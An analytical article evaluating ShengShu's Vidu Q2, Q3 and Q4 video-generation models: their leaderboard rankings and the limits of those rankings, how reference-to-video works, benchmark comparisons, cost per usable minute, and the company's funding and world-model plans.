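Arena, a separate service formerly known as LMArena, collects blind votes from the public. Its image-to-video leaderboard of 10 February 2026 ranked a ShengShu model seventh of 33, with a score of 1351 ± 8 from 18,306 votes (Arena, 2026). OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, a copy of that month's leaderboards, identifies the model as Vidu Q3 Pro. Q3 was not on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard at the time.

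Q3 ranked seventh, but all six entries above it were versions of Grok Imagine or Veo 3.1, so ShengShu was third among companies. Q3 was expected to win 43 percent of the votes against the leader, a version of Grok Imagine with 1402 points. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model, 12 points ahead of Alibaba's Wan 2.5, but that lead was within the margin of error, and Arena gave Q3 a rank range of 7 to 8.

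Q3 was 107 points above Vidu Q2 Turbo and 127 above Vidu Q2 Pro, which suggests that voters would choose it over its predecessors about two thirds of the time. Much of this gain may come from the sound. Unlike Artificial Analysis, Arena ranks silent clips and clips with sound together, and it lists some of Google's models both ways:

| Model and task | With audio | Without | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
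| Veo 3, text-to-video | 1340 | 1256 | 84 |
| Veo 3 Fast, text-to-video | 1350 | 1251 | 99 |
| Veo 3, image-to-video | 1331 | 1254 | 77 |
| Veo 3 Fast, image-to-video | 1322 | 1256 | 66 |

Sound alone added 66 to 99 points to Google's scores. If Arena showed Q3 with sound and Q2 without it, the improvement in the picture could be quite small. The two Q2 scores are also based on only about 2,500 votes each.

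### Vidu Q3's position since then

By August, Q3 Pro was 17th of 31 on Artificial Analysis's with-audio image-to-video board, with 1,060 points. In late October it was 16th of 23, with 1,016 ± 15, on *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a revised version of the same board. The fall in its image-to-video scores, from 1,351 in February to 1,060 and then 1,016, does not show that Q3 got much worse. Taken literally, the first two scores would mean that the Q3 of February beats the Q3 of August in 84 percent of votes.

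The scores can't be meaningfully compared because their scales have different zero points. In August, Artificial Analysis anchored its scale by fixing Seedance 1.5 pro at 1,000. By October it had switched the anchor to the Pro version of Kling 3.0 at 1080p, a stronger model, and the change lowered almost every score. Arena uses a different scale, along with different voters, prompts and competing models. Even two leaderboards with the same anchor have separate votes, so scores of 1,060 for text-to-video and 1,060 for image-to-video would not mean equal quality.

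Comparing Q3 with the same competitor on both dates avoids the problem of the anchor:

| Date | Q3 Pro | Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | Q3's lead | Q3's rank range | Kling's rank range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | 1,060 | 1,071 | −11 | 17–18 | 11–16 |
| October | 1016 | 1000 | +16 | 13–17 | 18 |

Q3 was clearly behind Kling in August and ahead by a small but clear margin in October. Q3 is unlikely to have improved in between. The number of votes behind its score had fallen from 15,203 to 4,953, so Artificial Analysis must have discarded many old votes. A confidence interval accounts for random variation among votes collected under the same conditions, but not for changes in the voters, the prompts or the model version being tested. Such changes can evidently reverse the order of two similar models.

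Q3's distance from the best models is much clearer. The October leader, MiniMax H3, had 1140 points, so Q3 should win about a third of the votes against it. The top seven models were within 19 points of each other and at least 105 ahead of Q3. Q3 Pro tied for fourth among Chinese image-to-video models that month on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that uses a different kind of test, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026).

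Q3 Turbo is faster than Q3 Pro but ranked lower on the October board. It was 20th with 967 points, so voters would be expected to prefer Pro in about 57 percent of comparisons.

Q3 is no longer the top-ranked Chinese model at Arena either. In the rankings for 9 to 15 November, the highest-ranked Chinese models on the video board were Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh place and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in eighth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

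### How Artificial Analysis changed its test

Artificial Analysis originally let any visitor to its website vote, and it still had a public voting page in mid-January 2026. It has since replaced public voters with screened private evaluators, who are presumably paid. The timing of the change is slightly unclear, because Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* credited the scores to private evaluators in May, but the leaderboard still credited "blind user votes" in June. In October, the silent image-to-video scores still included public votes from before 2026, but the with-audio scores included none.

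Public votes no longer count on any of the video boards, according to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. For text-to-video with sound, a comparison now works like this:

1. A computer picks one of ten uses, such as advertising or animation, and one of ten abilities, such as physics or camera control. It then draws a prompt for that combination from a set of 1,000.
2. The evaluator reads the prompt and a few hints about what to look for, and watches two clips with headphones on. Both clips have the same average loudness, because people tend to prefer louder sound.
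3. The evaluator can vote once each clip has played for at least 8 seconds.
4. About one comparison in five is a check to which nearly everyone gives the same answer. If an evaluator fails these checks, Artificial Analysis deletes all the votes from that session.

These rules make careless or dishonest voting harder. On a public website, for example, a company could ask its fans to vote, and some of them might recognize its model's style. But screened evaluators following hints may not have the same taste as ordinary viewers scrolling through clips on a phone.

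Artificial Analysis also makes its prompts deliberately hard so that they separate the best models, and it retires prompts that no longer do. This makes the ranking more informative, but it can overstate the differences customers would notice. If two models can both produce a decent shot of a rotating shoe, a shop that needs only that shot has little reason to care which one renders breaking glass better.

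New prompts can reorder even models from the same company. In June, LTX-2.3 Fast led LTX-2.3 Pro by 18 points for text-to-video with sound. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which uses the new prompt set, Pro leads Fast by 49 points.

### The seconds that nobody judged

The standard clip is now 10 seconds long. Q3 can generate up to 16 seconds, so its score doesn't cover the last six seconds of its longest clips. Evaluators can vote after eight seconds, so they may not see the last two seconds of a standard clip.

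The votes on 10-second clips don't test any part of Q3's 16-second clips, including the first 10 seconds. Q3 generates all the frames of a clip together, so generating a 10-second clip is a different task from generating the first 10 seconds of a longer one. It is also easier, because there are fewer tokens and less time for a face to change.

In January the clips were probably shorter. As late as June, Artificial Analysis' *Vidu Q2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* used 5-second clips to measure speed and price. The voting clips may have differed in length, but both tests use 10-second clips today, so both probably used 5-second clips then. If so, the rank in ShengShu's announcement came from clips less than a third as long as the 16 seconds cited in the same announcement, and a limit of 8 or 10 seconds would not have put competitors at a disadvantage.

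There is little other evidence on the longest clips. *Vidu Q3 Review* (2026) reports characters drifting in clips longer than 12 seconds. This is only one reviewer's impression, but the leaderboard doesn't cover clips that long.

### What a preference vote can measure

Preference votes are still the best general measure of video quality. A viewer notices at once if the baker's hand passes through the tray or the thud comes too late, and can weigh that fault against the lighting and the voice. Automatic measures predict people's choices little better than chance, as the *VA-Judger* test showed. Blind votes also help prevent bias toward famous names, and they don't depend on examples chosen by the company.

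The score measures how consistently people prefer one model to another, not how much better it is. If model A's clips were always very slightly sharper than model B's and otherwise identical, A might win 90 percent of the votes, a lead of 382 points, although most customers would be equally happy with either. The scores are also purely relative, so they could all stay the same even if every model on the board became twice as good.

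Viewers also can't reliably judge whether a clip is correct when they don't know what it should look like. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reports that when journalists asked leading AI video services for particular dances, none of the resulting videos showed the requested dance. A voter who doesn't know the dance could easily choose the smoother of two wrong performances.

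Each vote also compares only two clips. Someone making a short drama needs a baker to look and sound the same in all ten clips, and a model could win many single comparisons while giving her a new face each time. A model that makes a superb clip nine times out of ten and an unusable one the tenth time would still have a very high score, but a customer who needs ten usable clips in a row would get them on the first try only 35 percent of the time.

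The overall score also averages over many uses that a particular customer may not have. Dialogue and lip sync are only one of the ten abilities in the current text-to-video test with sound, so roughly nine tenths of the comparisons mainly concern something else. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking for each ability once it has enough votes. ShengShu sells Vidu Q3 for dramas with talking characters, so the dialogue ranking would be more useful than the overall one.

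## Generating video from reference images and clips

Image-to-video uses the uploaded picture as the first frame, while reference-to-video uses it only to determine who or what should appear. Suppose the bakery clip opens on the baker's back as she takes bread out of the oven. An image-to-video model given this frame has no picture of her face, so it has to invent one when she turns around. A reference-to-video model can use her portrait for every frame that shows her face.

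ShengShu hasn't disclosed how Vidu processes references. *Phantom* (Liu, Ma et al., 2025), a paper by ByteDance researchers, describes a method that is a good substitute.

### How references enter the model

Phantom turns each reference picture into two sets of tokens. An autoencoder, like the one that compresses the video, preserves fine detail such as the pattern on an apron. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, captures the general content, such as a smiling elderly woman. Phantom adds the detailed tokens to the video tokens and the general ones to the tokens of the prompt:

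*F*ᵥ = video tokens ⊕ detailed reference tokens

*F*ₜ = prompt tokens ⊕ general reference tokens

The sign ⊕ means putting one list after the other. Training counts errors only on the video tokens, so the network learns to use the references without having to reproduce them.

The detailed tokens matter more than the general ones. Phantom scored 0.714 for similarity to the reference picture with both sets, 0.693 without the general tokens and 0.512 without the detailed ones.

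To save computation, Phantom divides the video into small windows and computes attention within each. It includes a copy of the reference tokens in every window, so it can use the baker's portrait as directly when generating her face in second 7 as in second 1.

At each denoising step, the model makes three estimates: *u* with neither text nor pictures, *i* with the pictures only, and *p* with both. It then combines them:

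*u* + 3(*i* − *u*) + 7.5(*p* − *i*)

This extends the guidance formula for ordinary text-to-video. The first weight amplifies the effect of the pictures, and the second amplifies what the text adds.

If Vidu works in a similar way, reference clips require a lot of computation. Under the compression assumed earlier, a 1080p picture is 8,100 tokens and a 5-second clip is 243,000. Two such clips would contain more tokens than the 8-second video they help generate, and would multiply the number of token pairs by five. A developer can shrink the references first, but the computation required is probably one reason for the limits on Vidu Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro. The model accepts up to seven pictures, or four pictures and two clips, and returns at most 8 seconds of video, according to the *Vidu* page of the reseller fal.ai.

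### Why characters blend or drift

The simplest way to train such a model is to cut a picture of a person out of a video and train the model to recreate the video from it. But the model then learns to copy the expression and pose in the picture, even when the prompt describes something else. Liu and colleagues instead paired pictures and videos of the same subject from different clips. They used a similarity score to remove pairs that were nearly identical, which encourage copying, and pairs that probably showed different subjects.

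With several references, the model also has to match each picture to a character. Every video token can draw on every reference, so the model relies mainly on the prompt's wording to connect the second picture to the customer. In one of Phantom's tests, the prompt "A family of three is having a meal at the table" produced mixed-up people. Describing each person's clothes separately solved the problem. Training and prompting with distinct descriptions raised the success rate for several subjects from 65 to 95 percent.

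*ID Crafter* (2026) addresses the same problem inside the network. In every block, each subject's tokens first attend only to one another, which consolidates that subject's features before later stages integrate them.

Drift, where a face starts out right but changes later, is a separate problem. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) compared 5-second and 15-second clips from three commercial models. Three measures of inconsistency were 19 to 26 percent higher in the longer clips, and a fourth was 3 percent higher. A reference gives the model a constant target, but in a longer clip the model has to keep matching it for longer.

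### A scene with two characters and a tray

Suppose a user wants the baker to serve a particular customer from a particular tray, and uploads four pictures and a clip:

| Upload | What the model should take | What it should ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portrait of the baker | face and hair | the garden behind her |
| Photograph of the customer | face and green raincoat | his pose |
| Photograph of a copper tray | shape, colour and dents | the table under it |
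| Picture of the empty shop | counter, shelves and walls | nothing in particular |
| Clip of a waiter setting down a heavy pot | the movement of the arms and back | the waiter, the pot and the restaurant |

Atlas Cloud's *Vidu Q2 Pro Reference-to-Video* lets users name each subject and refer to it in the prompt with an @ sign. Following that format, the prompt might be:

*@baker, a grey-haired woman in a white apron, sets @tray on the counter in @shop, moving like the waiter in video 1. She tells @customer, a young man in a green raincoat, "Careful, it's still hot." He pulls his hand back.*

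The prompt determines who carries the tray, who speaks, what she says and how he reacts. It also repeats some of what the pictures show, which helps the model tell the two people apart. The inputs don't specify the camera movement, the time of day or what the back of the raincoat looks like, so the model has to make them up.

The portrait doesn't contain a voice either. Novita AI's *VIDU Q2 Reference Image to Video*, another reseller's page, lists a voice ID for each subject. A user could set this ID to keep the baker's voice the same in the next clip.

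*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a scene like this can go wrong. In an identity swap, the customer would serve the baker. In attribute leakage, the baker's apron might turn green. In identity splitting, the model might generate two bakers if the user uploaded a second portrait of her from the side.

### What ShengShu released

The first version of Vidu Q2 to use reference images, from October 2025, accepted up to seven, while Google's Veo 3.1 accepted three. TMTPost's *ShengShu Launches New Generative AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI's Sora* describes a test scene in a car factory, with a battery, a robot bearing the logo of manufacturer Siasun, and a number on a screen labelled in Chinese. Vidu got all of them right. Veo 3.1 got the Chinese text wrong, and Sora 2 replaced the Siasun logo with Nissan's. The result is encouraging but comes from only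 one scene.

Vidu Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro added support for clips as input in January 2026. A clip can show a movement to imitate or be the video the user wants to change. Both kinds go into the same field on fal.ai, so the user has to specify in the prompt how the clip should be used.

ShengShu Technology says users can add, remove or modify elements "without regenerating an entire sequence". This may only mean that the rest of the video should look the same afterwards, since a diffusion model can generate a whole new clip that closely follows the old one. In tests by ByteDance, a competitor, Vidu Q2 Pro was the weakest of four models at keeping the rest of the video unchanged. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 2.22 out of 5 for Vidu Q2 Pro, 2.78 for Kling O1, 3.09 for Kling 3 Omni and 3.75 for ByteDance's own model.

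Reference Hub supplies reference material for users who have none of their own. Its 200 or more entries, which ShengShu calls "subjects", fall into eight categories: camera movement, composition, narrative structure, visual style, scene design, character performance, abilities and mood.

Vidu Q3 Reference-to-Video followed on 13 April 2026. It combines references for characters, places, costumes, props and styles with Q3's native audio, including the five categories of sound described earlier. MarTech Series also lists six kinds of visual effects: particles, fluids, dynamic motion, camera movement, transitions and lighting. However, Q3 accepts less reference material than Q2 Pro. Atlas Cloud's *Vidu Q3 Reference to Video* gives a limit of four images and mentions no reference clips. Vidu Q4 Preview later raised the limit to 15 images and added three audio references.

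### Whether "anything" could be a reference

ShengShu Technology claimed that Q2 Pro was the first video model to accept "anything" as a reference, but Kuaishou had already released a model that mixed pictures and clips, Kling O1, in December 2025. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) noted that Kling O1 combined text, image and video inputs in one prompt and apparently edited videos too. Kuaishou marketed it as the "world's first" "unified multimodal video model", a claim S&P Global advised readers to treat with some skepticism.

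In earlier research, *VACE* (2025) combined subject pictures with video editing to swap an object in an existing clip. It also combined a reference frame with a sequence of poses to animate a character.

ShengShu has a better case on the range of references. By ByteDance's count, Vidu Q2 Pro supported 13 of 22 types of reference, editing and extension task, and Kling O1 supported 10. For example, Vidu, unlike Kling O1, could take a person's appearance from a clip. ByteDance had no obvious reason to favor Vidu, so this count is fairly good evidence that Q2 Pro accepted a wider range of references than its closest predecessor.

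But 13 out of 22 falls short of "anything", and ByteDance found that neither Vidu nor Kling O1 supported references for visual effects, one of the examples ShengShu gives. Fal.ai does provide a sample prompt for copying the effects from a clip, so the service accepts such requests, even if ByteDance didn't count the result as support.

One of ByteDance's tables lists Vidu as accepting a picture and an audio recording together, but another marks the same task as unsupported. Fal.ai has no field for audio files, so the second table is probably right, at least for that service. If Q2 Pro did have the widest range of any model, it kept that lead for only a week or two, until Seedance 2.0 was released in early February. Seedance 2.0 accepted nine pictures, three clips and three audio files, and supported 20 of the 22 tasks.

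### How well Vidu follows references

A model can accept a reference and still make poor use of it. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVBench*, tested 11 models on 813 cases. The prompts deliberately left out what the references showed, so a model couldn't succeed by reading the text alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the clips against checklists, and a separate set of automatic tools measured video quality. These are some of the scores out of 100:

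| Model | People, objects, scenes | Several of these together | Movement | Style | Structure | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vidu Q2 Pro | 71.9 | 72.1 | 47.7 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 59.5 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 76.0 | 76.0 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 71.1 | 68.6 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| MiniMax H3 (open) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Bernini (open) | 69.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 69.4 | 57.0 |

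"Structure" means material such as line drawings and rough storyboards. Vidu came last overall among the six closed models, though several of the others were newer. It was close to its rivals at combining people and objects, which ShengShu had worked on longest, but far behind at copying movement.

The movement score is the average of three parts: fidelity to the reference, following instructions and video quality. Vidu scored nearly 90 for following instructions, so the other two parts must average only about 27. Li and colleagues describe its video quality as competitive, so its fidelity to the movement must have been very low. Vidu Q2 Pro also did poorly in ByteDance's tests, scoring 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 5 for matching a reference movement. In the bakery scene, the baker would probably look right but put the tray down without copying the waiter's movement.

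In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work on Kling, tested Vidu Q3-Mix, a version of Q3 that accepts several references. The main test has 300 prompts, each with three reference views. Q3-Mix came last among six closed models for assigning identities, actions and voices correctly (4.36 out of 5; the best score was 4.64) and for preserving detail (4.36; the best was 4.85). Its anatomy score of 3.30 was lower than that of SkyReels-V3, an open model. It did better on lip sync, ranking third, although the measure gives higher scores to faces that stay still and look at the camera.

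Pasting the reference into the video raises its similarity score, so Zhang and colleagues multiply that score by a factor between 0 and 1 for how naturally the subject fits the scene. This moved Q3-Mix up from sixth to fifth of eight models, while SkyReels-V3 dropped from fifth to last. Vidu's characters matched their references less closely than some rivals' did, but they fit the scene more naturally.

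### The SuperCLUE ranking

When ShengShu launched Q3 Reference-to-Video, it announced that Q3 had topped SuperCLUE's first global leaderboard for generating video from references. SuperCLUE is a Chinese testing group that grew out of CLUE, a set of benchmarks for Chinese language models. *Vidu Q3 Review*, a summary of an article by the Chinese AI publication Machine Heart, adds that Q3 led in both tasks, one with a single reference picture and one with several. It dates the result to launch day, so SuperCLUE may have had early access to the model.

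ShengShu's announcement doesn't list the rivals, judges or scores. The choice of rivals is especially important because Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 were both available by April, and three months later both beat Q3-Mix at assigning identities and preserving detail. SuperCLUE may have left them out, used easier prompts or given more weight to something Q3 does well.

ShengShu was careless about another ranking in the same announcement. The company said Q3 ranked first in the world on Artificial Analysis at launch, but in January it had claimed second place. I would give the SuperCLUE result little weight without the full table.

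## Production use, prices and the company's growth

In January, ShengShu claimed that Vidu had taken AI video "from experimentation into large-scale production use". The company credits this to "China Speed", its term for quickly turning new research into tools for everyday work.

Between September 2025 and October 2026, ShengShu released Q2, Q3, two live-video models and a preview of Q4. These rapid releases don't show that anyone has finished a film with the models. Better evidence of production use would be finished works that the public can watch, a low cost per usable second, or repeat customers.

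### Users, videos and customers

ShengShu Technology reported totals of more than 40 million creators, 10,000 developers and business customers, and 500 million videos since Vidu's launch in April 2024. It said over 70 percent of the videos came from commercial projects. Q3 had been out for three days when the company reported these figures, so practically all of the videos came from earlier models.

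Creators made an average of 12.5 videos each in 21 months, which is at most about two minutes of video at no more than 10 seconds per clip. Most of them probably tried Vidu and left, but the average could include a small group of very heavy users. If the 10,000 developers and business customers made all of the commercial videos, they made about 35,000 each, which leaves fewer than four for each ordinary creator. This is plausible because some of those customers run apps with many users of their own.

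It also makes the 70 percent figure hard to interpret. ShengShu doesn't define "commercial", and a personal video might count if someone made it in a business customer's app.

ShengShu's revenue suggests that many of the videos earned very little. Pandaily's *Shengshu Technology Secures Hundreds of Millions in New Funding* (2025) put annual recurring revenue, or current subscription income projected over a year, at about $20 million in September 2025. Users had made 400 million videos by then and made another 100 million by the end of January, a pace of roughly 275 million a year. At September's revenue, that is about 7 cents per video, or 10 cents if all the money came from commercial videos. By comparison, KrASIA's *AI video generation just got faster and cheaper with Shengshu’s Vidu 2.0* put the cost of Vidu 2.0 at about 3.75 cents per second. Revenue may have grown a lot by January, but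 many of the videos must have been free or heavily discounted.

In July 2025, Kuaishou's Kling had 45 million creators, 200 million videos and 20,000 business customers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). Its 2025 revenue was 1.04 billion yuan, or $150 million, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (2026). Kling earned about seven times as much as Vidu with roughly half as many videos, so the number of videos is a poor measure of professional use.

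ShengShu names three customers. Two of them, PhotoGrid and Pollo AI, are software platforms that offer Vidu's features to their own users. The third, the fashion brand Odin, uses Vidu in its own business to let shoppers try on clothes virtually. ShengShu also mentions production teams working on "long-form narrative projects", but doesn't name the teams or the projects.

### Animation and short drama

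Independent accounts of Vidu productions seem to be rare. The best-documented examples come from the company and are older than Q3. In June 2025, ShengShu Technology announced a deal with Luo Yan and D.T. Carpenter's Aura Prods. to produce an animated series. It also named a finished work, *Observer Paradox* by the independent animator Rou Shu Te Xiao, with more than 3 million views. That is decent evidence that one person could use Vidu to make something many people would watch, though it doesn't show how many clips the animator discarded.

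In February 2026 Wondershare, a listed Chinese software company, took a bigger risk on the technology by investing tens of millions of yuan in Vidu's developer. The two companies also agreed to work together on AI comic dramas, which are short serials in an animated comic style. Wondershare evidently thought the model was good enough to build a business on, but as a shareholder it now has a reason to praise the model.

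Luo, the chief executive, was more cautious in March than in January. While introducing a product for animated series, Luo said that single clips can look impressive but that "producing consistent narrative content at scale remains difficult", according to ShengShu Technology. Luo had a reason to stress this problem because the company was selling a solution to it, but the remark is still hard to reconcile with the claim six weeks earlier that large-scale production had arrived.

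The company also says the animation product uses an "audio-first generation pipeline" with several layers of lip-sync processing. This sounds more like fitting a face to a finished voice than generating sound and video together, as Q3 does, so ShengShu may not be relying on native audio for serial animation.

### The cost of a finished minute

Some clips are unusable, for example because the baker has six fingers or says the wrong line. If *P* is the price of a minute of generated video and *q* is the share of clips that a producer can use, a finished minute costs on average

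*P* / *q*

In October 2026, Q3 Pro cost $7.20 per minute at 1080p from ShengShu, according to Artificial Analysis. Cloudflare lists it at 15 cents per second, or $9 per minute. At ShengShu's price, a 15-second clip costs $1.80. If only one clip in five is usable, a producer has to generate 20 clips on average, for $36, to get the four needed for a minute of video.

| Model and seller | Every clip usable | One in three | One in five |
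| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 Turbo, from ShengShu | $3.90 | $11.70 | $19.50 |
| Q3 Pro, from ShengShu | $7.20 | $21.60 | $36.00 |
| Q3 Pro, from Cloudflare | $9.00 | $27.00 | $45.00 |

The shares of usable clips are illustrative, since ShengShu hasn't published how many clips its customers keep. The costs are averages. If one clip in five is usable, about one in eight finished minutes would take more than 30 attempts and cost over $54.

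Failures are more expensive in long clips. Suppose a fault is equally likely in any second, and one in three 15-second clips has none. About 69 percent of 5-second clips would then have no fault, and a finished minute would cost about $10 using 5-second clips, compared with $22 using 15-second clips. The producer would have to join twelve short clips rather than four long ones, and could often save a faulty long clip by cutting out the bad part. Even so, anyone who buys Q3 for its 16-second clips should expect to throw away more footage.

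Even $36 is little compared with wages. Someone has to write the prompts, watch the 20 clips, choose four and edit them, and two hours of that work at $30 an hour would cost $60. A model that needs fewer attempts saves money on both clips and labor.

#### Rivals' prices

The next table uses prices from the same October Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The last column gives the share of each model's clips that would have to be usable to match Q3 Pro's cost of $21.60 per finished minute, assuming one in three Q3 Pro clips is usable.

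| Model | Price per minute | Usable share needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | $2.55 | 12% |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | $3.90 | 18% |
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | $4.80 | 22% |
| MiniMax H3 Max | $5.76 | 27% |
| PixVerse V6 | $6.90 | 32% |
| **Vidu Q3 Pro** | $7.20 | 33% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $7.20 | 33% |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | $10.08 | 47% |
| Wan 3.0 | $12.00 | 56% |
| Seedance 2.0 | $22.45 | impossible |
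| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | impossible |
| Seedance 2.5 | $34.12 | impossible |

Q3 Pro was much cheaper than Seedance, so a customer would have to value Seedance's higher quality highly to pay the difference. If only 20 percent of Q3 Pro clips were usable, Seedance 2.0 would match its cost per usable clip if 62 percent of Seedance clips were usable.

MiniMax's models are a bigger problem for ShengShu. By October, H3 Max cost a fifth less than Q3 Pro, and voters on the same leaderboard clearly preferred it.

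Vidu's prices had risen since early 2025. Vidu 2.0 cost 3.75 cents per second, or $2.25 per minute. That was less than a third of Q3 Pro's price, though Vidu 2.0's clips were silent and lasted at most 8 seconds.

### Vidu Agent, Vidu Claw and cloud services

ShengShu sells two agents that handle the parts of making an advertisement beyond generating clips. ShengShu Technology says Vidu Agent opened for worldwide testing on 16 December 2025 and that developers could also build it into their own software. Its storyboard is probably the most useful part for keeping costs down, because a user can in principle replace one failed shot without paying for the others again.

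Vidu Claw, from 12 May 2026, automates more of the work. ShengShu Technology (2026) calls it an "AI CMO" (chief marketing officer). It runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, and uses Q3 to generate the video. Given a request for a short Instagram advertisement for running shoes, for example, it develops a concept, writes a script, draws a storyboard, and generates the shots, voiceover and music. It can also analyse trends beforehand and track the advertisement's performance afterwards.

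Most video services charge for every attempt, including the failures. Under Vidu Claw's "Video Plan", customers pay a subscription for finished advertisements, and ShengShu bears the cost of failed clips. If Q3 needs five attempts per usable shot, ShengShu pays for the four failures, so the offer suggests some confidence in the model. The value of the offer depends largely on who decides that an advertisement is finished, however, and ShengShu doesn't explain what happens when a customer rejects one.

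ShengShu's savings figures are hard to check. The company puts the total cost of an advertisement at about 1 percent of traditional production, but gives no example of either cost. It also says that Q3 cuts the cost of a one-hour production by up to $1,450. An hour of Q3 Pro costs $432 at October's prices, so the alternative would have to cost almost $1,900, or $31 per minute. Only Seedance 2.5 costs that much in the table above, and it didn't exist in May. ShengShu may have used other prices or included failed clips.

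In its faster mode, Q3 takes 80 to 150 seconds to generate a 10-second clip at 1080p. Twenty attempts in a row would take 27 to 50 minutes, so a short advertisement could plausibly be ready the same day.

Businesses can also get Vidu Q3 through Huawei Cloud, which added it to its catalogue of ready-to-use AI models in June 2026 for customers in marketing and content production. The listing matters most to companies that already keep their data and software with Huawei, because they can add video generation without signing up with another supplier.

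### Vidu Q4 Preview

ShengShu released a preview of Q3's successor, Vidu Q4, in October 2026. The preview still generates at most 16 seconds at a time, according to IT之家's *生数科技发布视频生成模型 Vidu Q4 Preview 预览版本，支持 2K、4K 输出* (2026), but it offers resolutions from 540p to 4K and 10-bit colour, which has 1,024 levels for each primary colour instead of the usual 256. It also takes more reference images than Q3 and adds audio references, which help a character keep the same voice. It works from images and references, and IT之家 doesn't list text-to-video among the preview's functions.

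The advertised price starts at 0.09 yuan per second, about 80 cents per minute. This is a launch discount and presumably applies to the lowest resolution, so it isn't comparable with the $7.20 per minute for Q3 Pro at 1080p. Cloudflare's price of $3 per minute for Q3 Pro at 540p is a fairer comparison.

The low price is meant for drafts, so a user can try several scripts and openings before making the final version in 2K or 4K. How much this saves depends on whether Q4 enlarges the chosen draft, which makes the result predictable, or generates a new clip, which can fail even though the draft was good.

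爱范儿's *我用 Vidu Q4 Preview 把奥特曼和 Dario 凑成男团，跳起了 APT* (2026), a test by a Chinese technology site, found that Vidu Q4 Preview was strongest in action, camera movement and effects. In a sword fight at a ruined temple, the characters performed the whole prescribed series of moves, without constant close-ups to hide their positions. In a flight out of a giant sandworm's mouth, the camera rolled sharply but still reached the same gap between the teeth.

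The acting was less consistent. A queen realizing a terrible truth paused, moved her eyes and then turned her head, which the testers found convincing. But when they recreated a famous scene from the Hong Kong film *King of Comedy*, in which a woman goes from laughing to sobbing in a taxi, the pacing felt unnatural. They also found problems with visual style and unwanted elements in the picture.

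The testers had early access, and the article includes an invitation code that gives new users free credits, so it isn't a fully independent review. It also doesn't report how many attempts the clips took. The testers did find, usefully, that giving each reference image a clear purpose mattered more than supplying many images.

### Funding and the planned listing

ShengShu raised close to 6 billion yuan (about $880 million) in three rounds between February and July 2026, according to *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (钟, 2026).

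| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | A+ | over 600 million yuan | Zhongguancun Science City, LINK-X Capital |
| April | B | nearly 2 billion yuan ($293 million) | Alibaba Cloud |
| July | B+ | $500 million (3.4 billion yuan) | not named |

The strategic investors in February included Wondershare and the picture agency Visual China, according to ShengShu Technology. Dou (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser* that the April round also included the China Internet Investment Fund, a national strategic fund.

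Alibaba is an awkward partner for ShengShu because it also develops the competing Wan models. Four days after the April round, the two companies agreed to work together on data storage, training, faster generation and expansion abroad. ShengShu will therefore probably pay some of Alibaba's money back to it for computing.

钟 puts ShengShu's value after the April round at more than $2 billion, about 100 times its annual recurring revenue in September 2025, the most recent revenue figure that seems to be public. Kling's owner, Kuaishou, was asking for a much lower multiple of about 36. The Standard's *Kuaishou's Kling AI seeks first pre-IPO financing for US$18 billion pre-money valuation* gives the valuation, and Feng (2026), in *Kuaishou beats estimates as Kling AI video generator’s revenue jumps 300%*, reports that Kling's revenue had reached an annual rate of roughly $500 million. ShengShu's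 revenue has probably grown since September, so the real gap may be smaller, but its investors were clearly paying for more than its current video business.

In August, 信報's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that ShengShu was considering listing its shares in Hong Kong, possibly in 2027, and could raise more than $500 million. The company and the two banks reportedly working on the plan declined to comment. ShengShu had already become a joint-stock company on 30 March, which 钟 describes as preparation for a listing. PixVerse and Kling have similar plans, so investors may soon be able to compare the three companies' audited revenues.

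### World models and Motubrain

ShengShu told investors in April that it would use their money to build a "general world model", which Reuters' *Chinese Startup Raises $293 Million to Tackle AGI with World Model* (2026) describes as a system that processes sensory information to simulate human perception and interaction. The company changed its description of itself to match. Its 2025 press releases called it a specialist in "Multimodal Large Language Models", but by May 2026 it called itself "the world's first general world model company".

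The term has no agreed definition, according to 亿邦动力网's *从视频到世界模型 生数科技在造具身智能的通用大脑* (2026), and some people apply it to ordinary video generation. In the stricter sense common in robotics, a world model predicts what will happen after a particular action:

*p*(next state | current state, action)

A video model such as Q3 estimates the probability of a video given a prompt. It can generate a video of a baker lifting a tray, but a robot needs to predict what will happen if it grips the tray by the left edge and lifts with a certain force, and to choose the right grip.

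ShengShu plans to build two kinds of model on one foundation. Its "world generation model" produces video and is the basis of Vidu, while its "world action model" controls robots, according to 刘 (2026), in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录*. The company and Tsinghua released an early action model, Motus, in December 2025. Motubrain followed in April 2026 as a general "brain" for different robot bodies, varied tasks and jobs with many steps.

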